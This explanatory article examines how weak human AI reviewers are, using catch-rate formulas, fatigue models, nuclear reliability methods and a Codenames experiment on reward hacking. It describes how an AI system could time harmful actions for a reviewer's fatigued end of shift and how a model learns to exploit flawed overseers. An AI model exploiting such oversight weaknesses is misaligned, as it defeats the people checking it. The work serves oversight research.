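# Simulated human overseers as a test of how strong AI oversight really is

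## What reviewers do in AI oversight and what safety estimates assume about them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns one or more people to monitor the system and intervene when risks arise. Under this definition, their work succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and AI companies build it into their products. The person who does the job may be called an overseer, an operator or a "human in the loop". The plainest term is *reviewer*, meaning someone who checks an AI system's output or action and can stop it.

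A *safety estimate* for such an arrangement is a figure for how often a harmful action would get through. It depends on how good the reviewer is, which people tend to overestimate. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a mistaken belief, common among organisations that use automated systems and the people those systems affect, that a human operator will inevitably detect and deal with any anomaly.

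One possible correction is to test an oversight scheme with a *simulated overseer*, which is a formula, program or language model that stands in for the reviewer and misses things roughly as people do. Whether this is worth doing depends on what reviewers do in practice.

### A coding agent that stops to ask

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a language model that reads a programmer's files, writes code and runs commands on the programmer's computer. In Manual mode, it can run commands that only read things, such as listing a folder, without the user's approval. Other commands bring up a prompt for approval. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a command that finds and deletes every ".tmp" file in the current folder and its subfolders. The prompt for this command appears every time, even if the user has saved a rule to allow it.

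This kind of prompt shows a short description, the command and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The programmer can answer yes or no. Many prompts also let the programmer answer yes and switch off future prompts for similar commands.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent proposes a command that deletes the files in its current folder. In a cache folder, the deletion is routine. One folder higher, the same command may remove files that another program still needs. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer has to know which folder the agent is in and remember what else is stored there. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent is usually also its overseer, and so has to pursue the task while judging whether each step is safe.

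Anthropic has since moved most of this work away from the programmer. The reason, according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they approve. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans start in "auto mode", in which an automated check allows or blocks each action, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Reviewers therefore see fewer cases, and those cases are probably harder.

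### Where AI control and scalable oversight rely on people

*AI control* means safety measures that should hold even if the AI system were trying to cause harm. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's approach. The company trains its agents to be safe and, as a second layer of protection, treats them as potential "insider threats", like rogue employees who already have access to the office. Other AI systems, which the company trusts more, read the agent's reasoning and actions and can block a harmful step.

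People also investigate the events that automated monitors flag. DeepMind's prototype monitor has reviewed a million coding tasks and escalates what it finds for human review. Most of the flagged events occurred because the agent misread an instruction or was overeager to finish the task, not because of adversarial intent. Investigators therefore spend most of their time on innocent mistakes, which prepares them poorly for the rare adversarial case.

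The *escalation rate*, the share of an AI system's actions that go to a person for a decision, can be very small. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one per ten thousand runs, triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to safety and security staff. Many of those came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests.

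The related field of *scalable oversight* addresses a different problem, which is how to help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. In one method, debate, AI systems argue against each other and a less capable judge, often a person, decides who is right. An early experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), tested a simpler method in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard questions. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it. This was encouraging, but the experiment measured accuracy over a whole set of questions, not the ability to spot one dangerous answer among hundreds of good ones.

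Reviewers also audit samples or batches of finished work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this slower "systemic" oversight, in which reviewers look for trends over days or weeks, from real-time oversight, in which they stop a single output before it does damage. An audit can't save the deleted files, but it may prevent later deletions.

The official literature recognises that human reviewers make mistakes. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists among the open problems how to keep scalable oversight reliable "even when systemic errors from humans are present". It also says that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends reserving human decisions for defined points such as irreversible or high-stakes steps, which makes each remaining decision matter more.

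### The basic formula

The simplest safety estimate has two terms:

Share of harm that gets through = share never reviewed + share reviewed × (1 − catch rate)

The *catch rate*, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of harmful items that a reviewer or check stops. Both shares in the formula are shares of harmful items, not of all traffic. A scheme that sends one action in ten thousand to a person could still show that person most of the harmful actions, if its automated checks are good at flagging them.

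If an oversight scheme sends 90% of harmful actions to a reviewer who catches all of them, 10% of harmful actions get through (0.10 + 0.90 × 0). If the reviewer catches only half, 55% get through (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50). The second estimate is five and a half times the first, even though the AI system and the software are the same.

The two assumptions about the reviewer also lead to different advice. Someone who assumes a perfect reviewer will want to review the last 10%, since that would bring the leak down to zero. With the 50% reviewer, full coverage would only lower the leak from 55% to 50%. Raising that reviewer's catch rate to 70% would lower it to 37% with coverage unchanged.

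Shah and Flynn name three quantities that DeepMind measures: coverage (the fraction of traffic that the monitors see), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviour caught) and time-to-response. The first two fit the formula well. But if recall describes the AI monitor alone, and a person has to confirm the alarm before anything happens, coverage times recall gives only the share of harm flagged to that person. Reading it as the share stopped assumes a perfect reviewer. Time-to-response matters because catching misaligned behaviour prevents harm only if it happens early enough. DeepMind accepts delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and wants real-time blocking for the worst ones.

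*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats effective oversight as reliable detection plus effective intervention. Intervention can fail even when detection works. The EDPS recounts how Poland's employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If an adviser spotted 90% of errors but felt free to correct only a third of those, the catch rate would be 30%.

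### Telling harmful from harmless

A reviewer could reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything, so a catch rate means little without the *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless items the reviewer wrongly stops. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, combines the two rates. Langer and colleagues propose it as the framework for human oversight, and Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task.

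In the usual version of the theory, every item leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Harmless items produce a bell curve of suspicion around a low average, and harmful items produce a bell curve of the same width around a higher one. The curves overlap. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain point, the *criterion*, which is the amount of suspicion a reviewer needs before objecting. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, that is, how well the reviewer tells harmful items from harmless ones whatever the readiness to object:

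d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A common measure of the criterion is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. A higher value means the reviewer is more reluctant to object.

Consider a reviewer who catches 50% of harmful items and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. The sensitivity is 0 − (−1.64), or about 1.6, and the criterion is about 0.8. A colleague who catches 80% and wrongly stops 21% has about the same sensitivity but objects more readily, with a criterion near 0. A manager could get the colleague's results from the first reviewer by telling them to be more suspicious. But no instruction will produce an 80% catch rate with only 5% false alarms, because that requires raising the sensitivity to about 2.5.

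Low *prevalence*, the share of reviewed items that are in fact harmful, pushes reviewers towards the reluctant end. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 prompts are harmful. The reluctant reviewer stops 5 of the harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, while the suspicious colleague stops 8 harmful ones and about 2,100 harmless ones. Few programmers would accept 2,100 needless interruptions to catch three more harmful prompts, though they might change their minds if one of those three damaged the production database.

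Low prevalence also makes everyday approval rates hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone is not enough to establish this, though it may well be true. A user who rejects 3% of prompts at random catches only 3% of harmful commands, but a user who stops every harmful command and occasionally rejects a harmless one can have the same 97% approval rate. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which commands were harmful, so Anthropic later slipped dangerous commands in front of 1,053 paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of them.

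### Four ways a reviewer falls short

A single number for the catch rate hides the reasons why it is low, and the reasons behave differently over time.

*Fatigue* lowers a reviewer's catch rate over minutes to hours. Psychologists call this decline during a monitoring task the vigilance decrement. A model of fatigue has to track how long the reviewer has been working, or how many items they have seen, and it should let the catch rate recover after a break.

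*Time pressure* depends on how long a reviewer has for each item. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which leaves under 15 seconds per answer for anyone who checks them all. Many tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. A shorter queue would help these reviewers, but rest would not. The time needed also varies with the judgement. The EDPS notes that confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is committing an offence. A suitable model makes the catch rate a function of seconds per item.

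*Over-trust* builds with good experience. A reviewer who has seen 500 harmless prompts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, so over-trust can start as sensible learning. It becomes dangerous when the system changes or meets a situation unlike the previous 500. In signal-detection terms, over-trust probably shows up mainly as a higher criterion, though a reviewer who stops reading the prompts also loses sensitivity. In the model, the reviewer's trust should depend on the system's record and drop sharply after a visible failure. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) notes that people can also trust a system too little and override accurate outputs.

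*Lost skill* develops over months. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its human operator gets, and the less ready that operator is when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a task with an AI agent from the start may never acquire the skill. The loss lowers sensitivity, so telling the reviewer to be more careful mostly produces more false alarms. It can also affect a whole team at once, in which case a second reviewer will tend to miss what the first one missed.

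The term "approval fatigue" covers at least two of these mechanisms. Limiting session length should help if programmers approve commands without checking them because they are tired, but not if they do it because the last few hundred commands were fine. A simulated overseer with the wrong mechanism could match the average catch rate and still lead to the wrong remedy.

### To break a scheme or to predict a number

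People may test an oversight scheme with a simulated overseer to find out whether the scheme breaks when the reviewer is worse than its designers hoped, or to estimate the share of harm that would get through in real use. Estimating that share demands much more of the simulation.

To show that an oversight scheme can fail, a simulated overseer only has to behave like a reviewer who could plausibly exist. The scheme described earlier puts 90% of harmful actions in front of a person. If its owners can tolerate 20% of harmful actions getting through, the formula requires reviewers to catch at least 89% of the ones they see. If reviewers who fall below that rate are common, the scheme has a problem even if nobody knows the true catch rate. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the scheme has been tested only against the kinds of bad reviewer that the testers thought of.

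This use particularly suits AI control, which assumes that the system might choose when to act harmfully. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions they review for most of an eight-hour shift and 20% in the last half hour. The average is 76%, which is the right figure for errors that occur at random through the day. If 90% of harmful actions are reviewed, 31% of those random errors get through. But a system that waits for the last half hour gets 82% of its harmful actions through. Outsiders could exploit the same weakness. Singapore AISI cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

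Predicting how much harm an oversight scheme will let through requires a catch rate measured on similar reviewers doing similar work, with a similar prevalence of harm. Results from a deliberately hostile test do not carry over. When the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, Anthropic's automated check missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns that this "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because the attacks were meant to find the check's weak points. The same caution applies to a simulated overseer designed to act tired and hurried. The harm it misses may be a good reason to redesign a scheme, even if it is a poor estimate of how much the scheme will miss in real use.

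## Mathematical models of a tiring reviewer

The simulated overseer that takes the least computation is a formula for the chance that a person judges the next item correctly, given how many they have already reviewed. Two papers from 2026 use such formulas, one for sorting images and one for approving the actions of coding agents. Nuclear engineers have estimated the reliability of human checkers since the 1970s and have compared some of their predictions with what real crews did.

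### A warm-up and a decline

"Learning to defer" is a branch of machine learning in which software decides, for each item, whether an AI model answers alone or a human expert takes over. Most of its methods treat the expert's accuracy as fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a method that models accuracy as a curve that depends on how many items the expert has handled so far.

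The curve has a short warm-up and a long decline. With n for the number of items handled, it runs:

Warm-up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ warm-up length)²

Decline: accuracy = base + (peak − base) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − midpoint)))

The start is the expert's accuracy at the beginning of the session, the peak is the highest accuracy they reach, and the base is the level their accuracy declines towards. The midpoint is the item at which accuracy falls fastest, when it is halfway between peak and base. The steepness, k, sets how sudden the fall is, and doubling it halves the number of items over which most of the fall happens.

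One of the paper's example experts starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% after two or three items and then falls towards 50%. Here k is 0.09, and the midpoint of a 100-item session is item 50. After 20 items the exponent is 0.09 × (20 − 50) = −2.7, and e^−2.7 is about 0.067, so accuracy is 0.5 + 0.45 ÷ 1.067, or about 92%. After 50 items the exponent is zero, so accuracy is 0.5 + 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 73%. After 80 items it is about 53%.

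This expert gets about 90% of the first 40 items right and about 60% of the other 60, which averages to about 72% over the session. A model with a fixed accuracy of 72% would therefore predict the right total number of errors but the wrong accuracy at almost every point in the session. Someone who measured the average over full sessions and then cut the queue to 40 items would badly underestimate the reviewer's accuracy.

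Zhang and colleagues took the shapes of the two phases from the psychology of practice and workload. They checked them against real people using Helen Cowley and Alastair Gale's 1997 work on mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, with no warm-up. The example expert's rate fell much further, from 95% to about 50%, but if the radiologists declined evenly, their average was also 72%. The shared average hides a difference that an AI system could exploit by waiting until the end of the session, when the radiologists would miss about a third of items and the example expert about half.

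The paper sets the formula's midpoint as a fraction of the session length, so in a session twice as long the decline comes twice as late. This is hard to defend as a claim about people. A manager who used the formula to choose the length of a shift would conclude that people take longer to tire when their shifts are longer.

### What the software gains by tracking fatigue

FALCON counts the items it hands to the expert. Items that the AI model answers alone leave the count unchanged. Each handover makes the expert slightly worse at later items, so the software has to learn which items are worth handing over. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer and a penalty if the expert's share of the items falls outside a set range, such as 55% to 65%.

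Zhang and colleagues used four sets of images to compare FALCON with four methods that assume a fixed expert. They scored each method by, in effect, its accuracy averaged over every division of labour, from all human to all AI.

| Images | FALCON | Best fixed-expert method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar100 (100 classes) | 74.0 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| MiceBone (microscope images of collagen fibres) | 86.1 | 84.6 | 1.5 |
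| Flickr10K (emotions in photographs) | 64.4 | 63.3 | 1.1 |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue slides) | 84.1 | 83.2 | 0.9 |

FALCON's gains are modest and grow with fatigue. On Cifar100, Zhang and colleagues trained every method separately for each pattern of fatigue. FALCON led by 0.8 points with an expert who hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue, as one would expect if its advantage comes from tracking the expert's state.

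The test experts followed the same family of curves as the training experts, so the results show only that software can exploit a curve like this if people follow one. The radiologist comparison does little to change this, because it applied the radiologists' decline to simulated experts labelling colon slides. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on simulated performance and that real people vary in ways the curve may miss.

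### Two assumptions that matter for approving actions

When FALCON's simulated expert makes a mistake, the program picks one of the wrong labels at random. This is a reasonable shortcut for images in 100 classes. A reviewer of AI actions chooses between only two labels, harmful and harmless, so the same rule makes the reviewer as likely to mislabel a harmful action as a harmless one. A reviewer with 92% accuracy would catch 92% of harmful actions and wrongly stop 8% of harmless ones.

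In signal-detection terms, this reviewer's sensitivity falls from about 2.8 after 20 items to 1.2 after 50 and 0.1 after 80, while the criterion stays at zero all day. After 80 items, the reviewer stops 47% of harmless actions. Programmers who approve by reflex, by contrast, raise almost no false alarms and catch very little. A tester who applied FALCON's curve to permission prompts would therefore be simulating a reviewer who guesses at random, rather than the one who always approves, which is the actual concern.

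Accuracy is also the wrong quantity to track when harm is rare. If 10 prompts in 10,000 are harmful, a person who approves everything is 99.9% accurate. A better model would use separate curves for the catch rate and the false alarm rate, so that it could represent a tired reviewer drifting towards approval.

FALCON also allows no recovery within a session. The count of handled items falls only between sessions, a gap that represents a night's sleep. Zhang and colleagues left out short-term recovery to isolate the effect of each handover. This choice makes a large difference for the example expert, who averages about 88% over the first 50 items and 57% over the next 50. A break halfway through would raise the second average to about 73% if it removed half of the accumulated fatigue, and to about 88% if it removed all of it.

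In the published model, a break has no effect, so the only remedy a designer can find is to send the person fewer items. The formula also ignores time, so a hundred items in twenty minutes tire the expert as much as a hundred spread over a day. It treats easy and hard items as equally tiring, which Zhang and colleagues name as something to fix.

### When more review lowers safety

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea of a tiring expert to coding agents. It combines FALCON's idea of fatigue with the approach of DeCCaF, a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues. DeCCaF keeps each expert's error rate fixed, but it weights mistakes by how serious they are and limits how many cases each expert can take. That limit is a crude model of fatigue, in which an expert's accuracy stays constant until their last permitted case and they are unavailable afterwards.

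In Turan's model the reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × items beyond capacity)

Capacity is the number of actions the reviewer can review before tiring. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further action, reaching 90% at the 30th and 50% at the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

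An invented example shows how more review can then do harm. An agent proposes 100 actions, 20 of them dangerous. An automated check decides which ones a person sees. The person reviews those in order of arrival, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the queue.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average catch rate | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
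| 20 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 18 | 87% | 22% |
| 100 | 20 | 56% | 44% |

A reviewer who is shown 20 actions stays alert but never sees half of the dangerous ones. With 50, the reviewer tires a little but sees nearly all of them. Going from 50 to 100 adds the last two dangerous actions and 48 harmless ones, and the harmless ones use up attention the reviewer needed for the other dangerous actions. The reviewer catches about 11 dangerous actions with 100, compared with about 16 with 50. A graph of safety against the escalation rate is therefore shaped like an upside-down U.

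Turan ran the model on 125 actions of coding agents, chosen to be hard to judge and labelled by hand. Of these, 42 were labelled "safe", 52 "needs approval" and 31 "should be blocked", and Turan counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, so lowering the threshold raised the escalation rate.

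| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger that gets through at that rate | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a perfect reviewer, full escalation would always be safest. In a separate calculation without fatigue, Turan set the penalty for letting through an action that should be blocked at 50 times the penalty for a needless question, and found that escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. With the tiring reviewer, full escalation lets through more danger than the best setting at every capacity. Based on the table, capacity also seems to matter more than the threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees everything lets through 39%, slightly less than a reviewer with a capacity of 25 lets through at the best setting.

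Turan acknowledges that the upside-down U is "a direct consequence" of assuming a reviewer who gets steadily worse, and that no people took part. All the results come from one small set of actions with one person's labels, and even the paper's language-model reviewers agreed only moderately on what was risky.

The result also depends on the order of the queue. In the invented example, if the reviewer sees all 100 actions but starts with the 50 that the automated check found most suspicious, they catch the same 16 or so dangerous actions as before and have a small chance of catching the two in the other 50. About 19% of the danger gets through, compared with 22% when they see only 50. Full escalation is now the best of the three policies, even though the reviewer tires as before. Sorting is easy when people audit finished work but much harder with live prompts, because an agent is waiting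 for each answer. The upside-down U is therefore mainly a concern for live approval.

Turan's reviewer also catches everything when fresh, which the paper calls optimistic. A lower starting rate does not by itself change the pattern. If the reviewer catches 80% when fresh and declines in proportion, the three leaks in the example become 60%, 37% and 56%, so more review still helps at first and then hurts. The effect disappears if the reviewer is poor from the beginning and the catch rate has little room to fall. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, less than even a completely exhausted reviewer stops in Turan's model. At a constant 13.6%, the leaks would be 93%, 88% and 86%. More review would then help very slightly, and no choice of threshold would make the scheme safe.

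Enough reviews can exhaust any reviewer of this kind. If a session has 10,000 prompts and all are escalated, nearly all reviews happen after reliability has fallen to its assumed minimum of 0.2, so about 80% of the danger gets through. At that scale, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed minimum.

### How nuclear engineers count a second checker

Long before AI agents existed, nuclear engineers had to decide how much to rely on a human checker. They used human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how often people's errors will contribute to an accident. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator, trace the field to 1950s studies of aircraft weapons systems. Its best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann set out in Sandia National Laboratories'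 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

An analyst who uses THERP splits a job into steps and looks up an error probability for each. An operator following a long written procedure skips a step with probability 0.01 if the procedure has no boxes to tick, and 0.003 if it has boxes and the operator ticks them properly. The analyst then raises these probabilities to account for conditions such as stress, and lowers the final risk if someone else might notice the error.

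Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, show how much a second operator can reduce undetected errors. After a monthly test, an operator has to set an emergency diesel generator back to automatic start, and forgets with a probability of about 0.009. If the plant has a second operator check the switch, the check can fail because the supervisor never orders it (0.01), the second operator forgets to do it (0.001), or the second operator mistakes a wrong setting for the right one (0.05). In total, the check fails about 6% of the time. The probability that the first operator forgets and the check also fails is 0.009 × 0.06, or about 0.0005, so the check makes an undetected error about 17 times less likely.

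The largest of the three figures, 0.05, allows for over-trust. Bell and Swain explain that checkers strongly expect the switch to be in the right position and so tend to see it there. They add that a checker does not ordinarily bring such a large improvement. In another example, they give a supervisor's sign-off no credit because it "verifies only the operator's signature". They note that some plants mistake it for a check of the work. A person who approves an agent's command after reading only the agent's description of it is in a similar position.

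Later methods quantify fatigue and haste more directly. Kelly and Boring reproduce the worksheet for one of these, SPAR-H, which starts from a 1% chance that an operator misdiagnoses a problem. The analyst multiplies this by 5 if the operator's fitness is degraded and by 10 if they have barely enough time, about two-thirds of what the task normally takes. An operator who is both tired and rushed therefore has an estimated 50% chance of misdiagnosis. Unlike FALCON and Turan's model, the worksheet treats fatigue as either present or absent, so it cannot show when in a shift the risk is greatest.

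### When two checkers miss the same thing

THERP's most useful idea for AI oversight is probably its treatment of *dependence*, the tendency of two checks to miss the same items. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write its five equations as one. If m is the second person's ordinary miss rate, then:

Chance that the second misses what the first missed = d + (1 − d) × m

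The degree of dependence, d, is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence.

Bell and Swain apply this to two operators in a control room after a small leak of coolant. One works the panel while the other spends most of his time on the phone, guiding a colleague elsewhere in the plant. The panel operator skips a step with a probability of 0.02. If the man on the phone checked independently and was equally reliable, the probability that both would miss the step would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But he is busy and largely trusts the panel operator, so Bell and Swain judge the dependence to be high. His chance of missing a step that the panel operator has skipped becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51, and the chance that both miss it is 0.02 × 0.51, or about 0.01, some 25 times higher than if he checked independently.

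The same equation gives the following results for two reviewers of AI actions who each miss 20% of harmful ones.

| Dependence | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 100% | 20% |

The better the individual reviewers are, the larger the factor by which an estimate can be wrong if it ignores dependence between their misses. If two reviewers each miss 1% of harmful actions, one in 10,000 gets past both when their misses are independent, and about one in 200 when their misses are highly dependent. A safety case that multiplies several small miss rates together is therefore especially vulnerable to this error.

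The equation is sound as arithmetic, but little evidence supports the values of d. Yang and Park report that the handbook assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park have begun to estimate d using data from student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. Their first eight estimates range from about 20% to 100%, which would put most of them well above THERP's "moderate" level.

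These estimates deserve little weight so far. Each is based on 12 to 16 students, and one of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed both actions. All eight pairs of actions include at least one such double failure, which probably pushes the estimates up. The estimates also concern one person failing at two steps in a row, whereas the value of adding a reviewer depends on whether a second person misses what the first one missed.

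### How the predictions compared with real crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) describes the lessons from a direct test of this family of methods. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict how control-room crews would perform in simulated accidents. The researchers then compared the predictions with what crews did at the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway. According to the US regulator, the NRC, the study's main phases covered nine actions crews must take when a steam generator tube ruptures and four when a plant loses its feedwater.

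*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, which discusses the study, reports that analysts underestimated the probability of errors in one accident scenario and overestimated it in another. It describes the spread of the results as close to three digits, which presumably means nearly a factor of 1,000. The results depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience because the methods gave too little guidance. With one exception, only one team applied each method, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result came from the method or the analyst.

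This is a discouraging precedent for using a formula to predict what share of harmful actions will get past an AI oversight scheme. Nuclear analysts had decades of practice, written procedures and trained operators to describe. There is less room for an error that large when a reviewer misses 20% or 50% of harmful actions, since no miss rate can exceed 100%, but there is plenty when estimating the combined miss rate of several good checks in a row. Bell and Swain's method also excludes sabotage, which AI control has to account for.

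For uncertain numbers, their guide suggests running the calculation once with optimistic values and once with pessimistic ones, then checking whether the difference matters for the decision. In Turan's table, raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 to 50 only moves the best escalation rate from 64% to 72%, but it cuts the danger that gets through at that rate from 56% to 22%. Someone who trusted the general form of the model could therefore set a threshold without knowing the reviewer's capacity very well, but they would need to measure that capacity before they could say how safe the result would be.

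## Experiments that use simulated overseers

An AI system trained on a reviewer's judgements can learn what that reviewer misses. Formulas that model how a reviewer tires leave this out, because they assume the system behaves the same whoever is watching. To study it, researchers build a simulated overseer into the training. Some write the overseer as a short program with a known flaw. Others ask a language model to play the overseer, which is useful only if the model behaves enough like the people it stands in for.

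### A word game with flawed overseers

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025), a project from the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, uses a simplified version of the party game Codenames. Each board has six good words and four bad ones. A language model (Llama 2 7B) gives a one-word clue. A second program then picks words from the board in order of how close they are in meaning to the clue, and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it picks before that.

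Suppose the clue is "sea" and the closest words on the board, in order, are "whale", "ship", "beach", "salt", "storm" and "dress". If "beach" and "dress" are bad words, the clue scores 2.

The overseer is a Python function that estimates this score, and the language model learns to give clues that the overseer rates highly. The researchers wrote four main versions:

- The robust overseer checks every word and always gets the score right.
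- The lazy overseer skips two of the six good words. If it skips "ship", it gives the clue 1.
- The negligent overseer skips two of the four bad words. If it skips "beach", it gives the clue 4.
- The biased overseer checks every word but halves the measured closeness of two of the bad words, so it also tends to rate clues too highly.

The experiments combined these overseers with three protocols. In the base protocol, the overseer works alone. In "consultancy", the language model also lists the good words its clue is aimed at, and the overseer only decides whether the guesser will pick all of them. In "critiques", a second language model raises specific objections, for example that the guesser will pick "beach" before "salt". The overseer then only checks whether at least one objection is correct.

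In some runs, the language model also had an incentive to exploit the overseer: it earned extra reward when the flawed overseer rated a clue more highly than a flawless one would. The table gives the true scores over 4,096 games.

| Protocol | Overseer | True score | True score with the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Robust | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Base | Lazy | 3.06 | 2.71 |
| Base | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
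| Base | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | Robust or lazy | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques | Robust, lazy or negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Most of the damage does not show up in the overseers' own ratings. Without the incentive, the negligent overseer rated the model at 4.22 when its true score was 2.78. With the incentive, the overseer gave 4.00 when the true score was 1.73. Someone who saw only the ratings would think the incentive had lowered performance by 5%, when the true drop was 38%. They would also prefer this model to the one trained with the robust overseer, which got an accurate rating of 3.29. With a smaller flaw, where the overseer ignored just one bad word, an incentive half as strong lowered the true score by about 0.65 and the rating by only about 0.05.

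Laziness did less harm, because the lazy overseer overlooked merits and rated the model too low (2.40, against a true score of 3.06). A safety estimate should distinguish reviewers who stop reading before they reach the good points, which wastes useful work, from those who stop before they reach the problems, which lets harm through.

### Which flaws an aid repairs

In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, every protocol either fully corrected a flaw in the overseer or had no effect on it. Critiques fully corrected negligence, because an overseer who only checks objections never has to search through the bad words and so can't skip any. They did not correct bias, because checking an objection still requires comparing two words, which the biased overseer does wrongly. The paper acknowledges that this all-or-nothing result is "completely determined by the code".

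The split is unlikely to be this clean with people. Each simulated overseer has one flaw in one step, whereas someone too tired to look for problems is probably also too tired to check an objection properly. Still, the experiment suggests that it is useful to ask which step an aid removes and which human weaknesses affect the remaining steps. For example, a list of a command's risks saves a programmer from having to think of them, but it does little for one who assumes that the agent is usually right and skims the list.

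The table could also make critiques look more effective than they are. With a biased overseer and the incentive, the true score was 2.40 with critiques and 1.46 without, which looks like partial protection. But the researchers then replaced the language model with a search procedure that tried random clues and kept the one with the highest reward. Its true score was 1.16 both with and without critiques. The language model had probably not found the weakness yet, and the researchers think longer training might have produced larger effects. A scheme can therefore pass a test with a simulated overseer because the simulated attacker was too weak.

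A reader commenting on the experiment pointed out another reason for caution. Unlike critics in real debates, critics in this game can't gain from an objection that is convincing but wrong, because the best objection always names the bad word that really is closest to the clue. The researchers replied that the biased overseer covers this case, since it misjudges how close the bad words are. But that overseer errs by accepting bad clues, whereas a misleading objection would make it reject good ones.

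Critiques also saved a lot of work. The robust overseer made about 9 comparisons per clue in the base protocol, 4.5 in consultancy and 2.3 with critiques. These simulated overseers don't tire, so the lighter workload did not make them more accurate. A reviewer whose catch rate falls with workload, as in Turan's capacity model, would benefit both from the critiques themselves and from having less work.

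### Simulated teachers who err or skip

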